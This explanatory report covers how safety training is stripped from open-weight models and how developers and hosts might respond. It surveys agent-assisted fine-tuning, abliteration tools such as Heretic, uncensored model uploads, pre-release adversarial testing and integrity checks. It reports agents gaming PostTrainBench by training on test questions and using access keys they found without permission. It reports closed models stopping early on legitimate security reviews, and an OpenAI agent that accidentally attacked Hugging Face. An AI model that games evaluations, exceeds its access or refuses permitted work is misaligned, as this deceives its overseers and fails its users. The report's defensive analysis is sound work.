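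Even so, an agent that can do this probably has the engineering skill for an ordinary fine-tuning attack. Teaching a small model mathematics in ten hours is harder than training it to imitate 100 compliant answers, which took Yang and colleagues about an hour. The benchmark is much weaker evidence about models with trillions of parameters, or about defences like TAR that make fine-tuning unstable. It also doesn't test whether an agent would agree to remove safeguards. But GLM-5.2 did well on the benchmark, and an attacker could run that model privately and remove its refusals first.

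PostTrainBench can't detect accidental damage to safety training either, because its base models have had none and it measures only ability. Researchers could test for such damage with fairly little effort by giving agents safety-trained models and measuring the models' StrongREJECT scores before and after the agents modify them.

Rank and colleagues caught some agents breaking the rules to raise their scores. The agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, and used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. None of this was an attack on safety training, but a developer that gives an agent control of training should expect it to use whatever access it can find, including access nobody meant to give it.

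### An illustration: the Kimi K2.5 attack with less expert time

Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 until it refused only 5% of harmful requests took less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of an expert's time. In the following illustration, compute costs $500, the expert costs $100 an hour, and an agent takes over some of the expert's hours. The agent costs $25, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 cost for each model and benchmark in PostTrainBench. Nobody has shown that an agent could do this job.

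| Expert hours | Compute | Expert | Agent | Total | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500 | $1,000 | – | $1,500 | 33% |
| 5 | $500 | $500 | $25 | $1,025 | 49% |
| 1 | $500 | $100 | $25 | $625 | 80% |
| 0 | $500 | – | $25 | $525 | 95% |

With one hour of expert time, the attack costs less than half as much as the original. The compute alone still costs at least $500 unless the agent finds a cheaper way to train. An inefficient agent could cancel the saving. If the agent used three times as much compute as the expert, the attack would cost $1,625 with one expert hour, more than the original.

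The agent also changes which defences are worth having. Doubling the expert time needed would add $1,000 to the cost of the original attack, but only $100 to the version with one expert hour. Doubling the compute would add $500 to both, which is a third of the original attack's cost and 80% of the cheaper version's.

The price of the attack may matter less than who can attempt it. Few people know an expert who can fine-tune a very large model and is willing to remove its safeguards. An agent with the same skill would be available to anyone who could pay for it or run an open-weight version.

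### Modified models in circulation

Many attackers don't have to remove a model's safety training themselves, because others have already posted models without it. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) examined how such models spread. The team searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to classify them. They found 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on ordinary computers. These totals can't be compared directly with the July figure, which counts tags.

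Heretic, released in November 2025, made it possible to remove safety training without expertise. Before its release, people uploaded about 89 new original models with safety training removed each month. Over the next four and a half months, they uploaded about 338 a month. Heretic accounted for a little over half of these later uploads. Other methods accounted for the remaining 155 or so a month, so uploads would probably have grown without Heretic, but more slowly.

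More uploads don't necessarily mean more use, but 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. New applications started to increase in mid-2025, months before Heretic, as Ollama made modified models easy to install. Ollama is a tool for running models on one's own computer. Nearly a third of the applications use the Dolphin family of models, which is available through Ollama by default.

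An AI that produced more small models without refusals would therefore change little for people who want one. It could matter more after the release of a large new model, by shortening the wait for the first good modified copy.

How much that copy adds depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, earlier put the average gap since January at four months. The gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

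Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If the gap stays at about half a year, jailbreaking the best closed model gives an attacker a temporary advantage, because someone who waits can download a model with similar hacking ability and use it without filters.

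### Testing a deliberately weakened version before release

Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a developer assessing the risk of releasing one has to test a version without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The model could browse the web in the biology training, and the hacking training used practice challenges. The researchers then compared the result with other models.

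The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. The modified model was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's test is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because OpenAI had more expertise and compute than almost any attacker. But the test could only cover the methods available at the time, and the weights remain available as methods and AI helpers improve. Comparing a model with other open-weight models also becomes a weaker safeguard with every release, because small increases in ability that are each acceptable can add up to a dangerous level.

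Other developers have rarely published such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. They warn that without standard tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations.

### Staged release

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking ability and published their results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

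The testers tried K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on any of them, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of these tasks, so the results were a fair measure of what it could do without refusals. The published tests used K3 as Moonshot hosted it and included no version with extra training in hacking, so the results do not show the worst case.

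Eleven days is long enough for a first look, but hardly long enough for a project like OpenAI's. A hosted period only gives people advance warning unless the developer is prepared to delay or cancel the release of the weights when testers find a serious problem.

Casper and colleagues describe intermediate forms of access. A developer could give the weights to a small group first, or split the model so that some layers stay on the developer's servers. Splitting a model slows it down because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Attackers can also reconstruct the private part if it is small. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but so far this works only for models with tens of millions of parameters. None of these measures has any effect once the full weights are out.

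### Filters and approval for weight changes

Filters on a hosted model can limit the damage even if an agent inside the company weakens the model's refusals, as long as that agent can't change the filters too.

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can also use filters. These could cover many users of very large models, because those users can't run the models at home. But an attacker can pick a host without filters. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes Abliteration AI, a company that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals and doesn't offer the weights for download. Its customers don't need the skill to edit the model or the hardware to run it.

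A developer's simplest internal control is an integrity check. The company stores a hash of each approved model, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight does, and checks that the file still matches it before using the model. This would reveal if someone had swapped or secretly edited the file. It would also help companies that run downloaded models. The law firm Akerman suggests they ask whether they have controls against unauthorised changes to the models' weights.

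An integrity check can't determine whether a new version is safe, because every legitimate training run also changes the weights. To decide that, the company needs to test what the model refuses and what it can do, using the exact file it plans to deploy. The agent that did the training should not be able to run, edit or skip these tests. The testers should also see the training data, because the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues found little by questioning models alone. A person can then use the results to decide whether to approve the release.

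These are standard precautions in software security, but there seem to be no published measurements of how well they work against a capable agent that trains models. The time and compute they require are easier to predict. An agent may produce dozens of versions a day, and testing each one thoroughly could take more of both than training it. A developer could let the agent experiment freely on isolated copies and require full tests only for versions that will reach users or train other models.

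### Rules for sites that host models

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes. Weidmann, who made Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration just turns a model into "an answering machine".

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed online, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other accounts openly advertise for hacking also stayed online. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only the one.

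Removing a single upload achieves little once other people have copied it. According to 10a Labs, other accounts have published about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 original models, and some models are also available through Ollama. A rule aimed at the people who make the copies might do more. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, whereas 61% of the original producers had published only one model. One of those three accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though others could take over its work.

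GitHub, which hosts the code for the removal tool Heretic, allows software that people could misuse, provided it has educational value and benefits security research overall, as Akerman notes. Taking down Heretic would not affect the models that people have already made with it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice apply to open-weight models.

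Hosting rules are therefore best at making modified models harder to find and install. The growth in applications closely followed Ollama's development, so this could prevent a good deal of casual misuse. But it would do little to stop a determined attacker, who can edit the original model in an afternoon.

### Defenders who need open weights

Some defenders also want models that don't refuse. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in his team's own software. One stopped early, and the other service proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. After an OpenAI agent accidentally attacked Hugging Face, the company also turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models would not help with its defence.

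The problem is real, though Ng has an interest in the matter because his team makes an open-source agent that competes with closed developers' agents. When someone asks a model to find flaws in a program, a filter often can't determine whether that person owns the program. Developers could reduce the problem by verifying security professionals and giving them fewer restrictions, though small teams might still struggle to qualify.

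These defenders did not need abliterated models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When an unedited model already complies with such requests, editing it adds risk for little gain. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* warns that an edited model deployed as an agent makes decisions differently, so a company deploying one would have to test its judgement again.

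AISI also lists other advantages of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their work and rely on it without fear that the developer will withdraw it. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Safety research also depends on open weights. Without them, Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction, and Qi and colleagues could not have discovered how easily TAR fails.

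The case for restriction is that a release can't be undone and that refusals offer almost no protection afterwards. Open-weight models still lag behind the best closed ones, so Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that they have advanced enough that limiting access to closed models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, no longer keeps hacking ability from attackers. K3 failed completely at a task that the best closed models managed about half the time, which is a substantial difference. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

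Refusal rates are a poor guide to whether a developer should release a model. Withholding a model that adds little to what people can already download barely hinders attackers and mostly inconveniences everyone else. The argument for withholding is much stronger when a version without refusals would be the first open-weight model with some dangerous ability, especially an ability that defenders can't respond to quickly.

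Equal access to a model doesn't always help attackers and defenders equally. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the updates had reached users. The defenders had already found and fixed those flaws, but an attacker with the same model could still exploit them until people's browsers updated.
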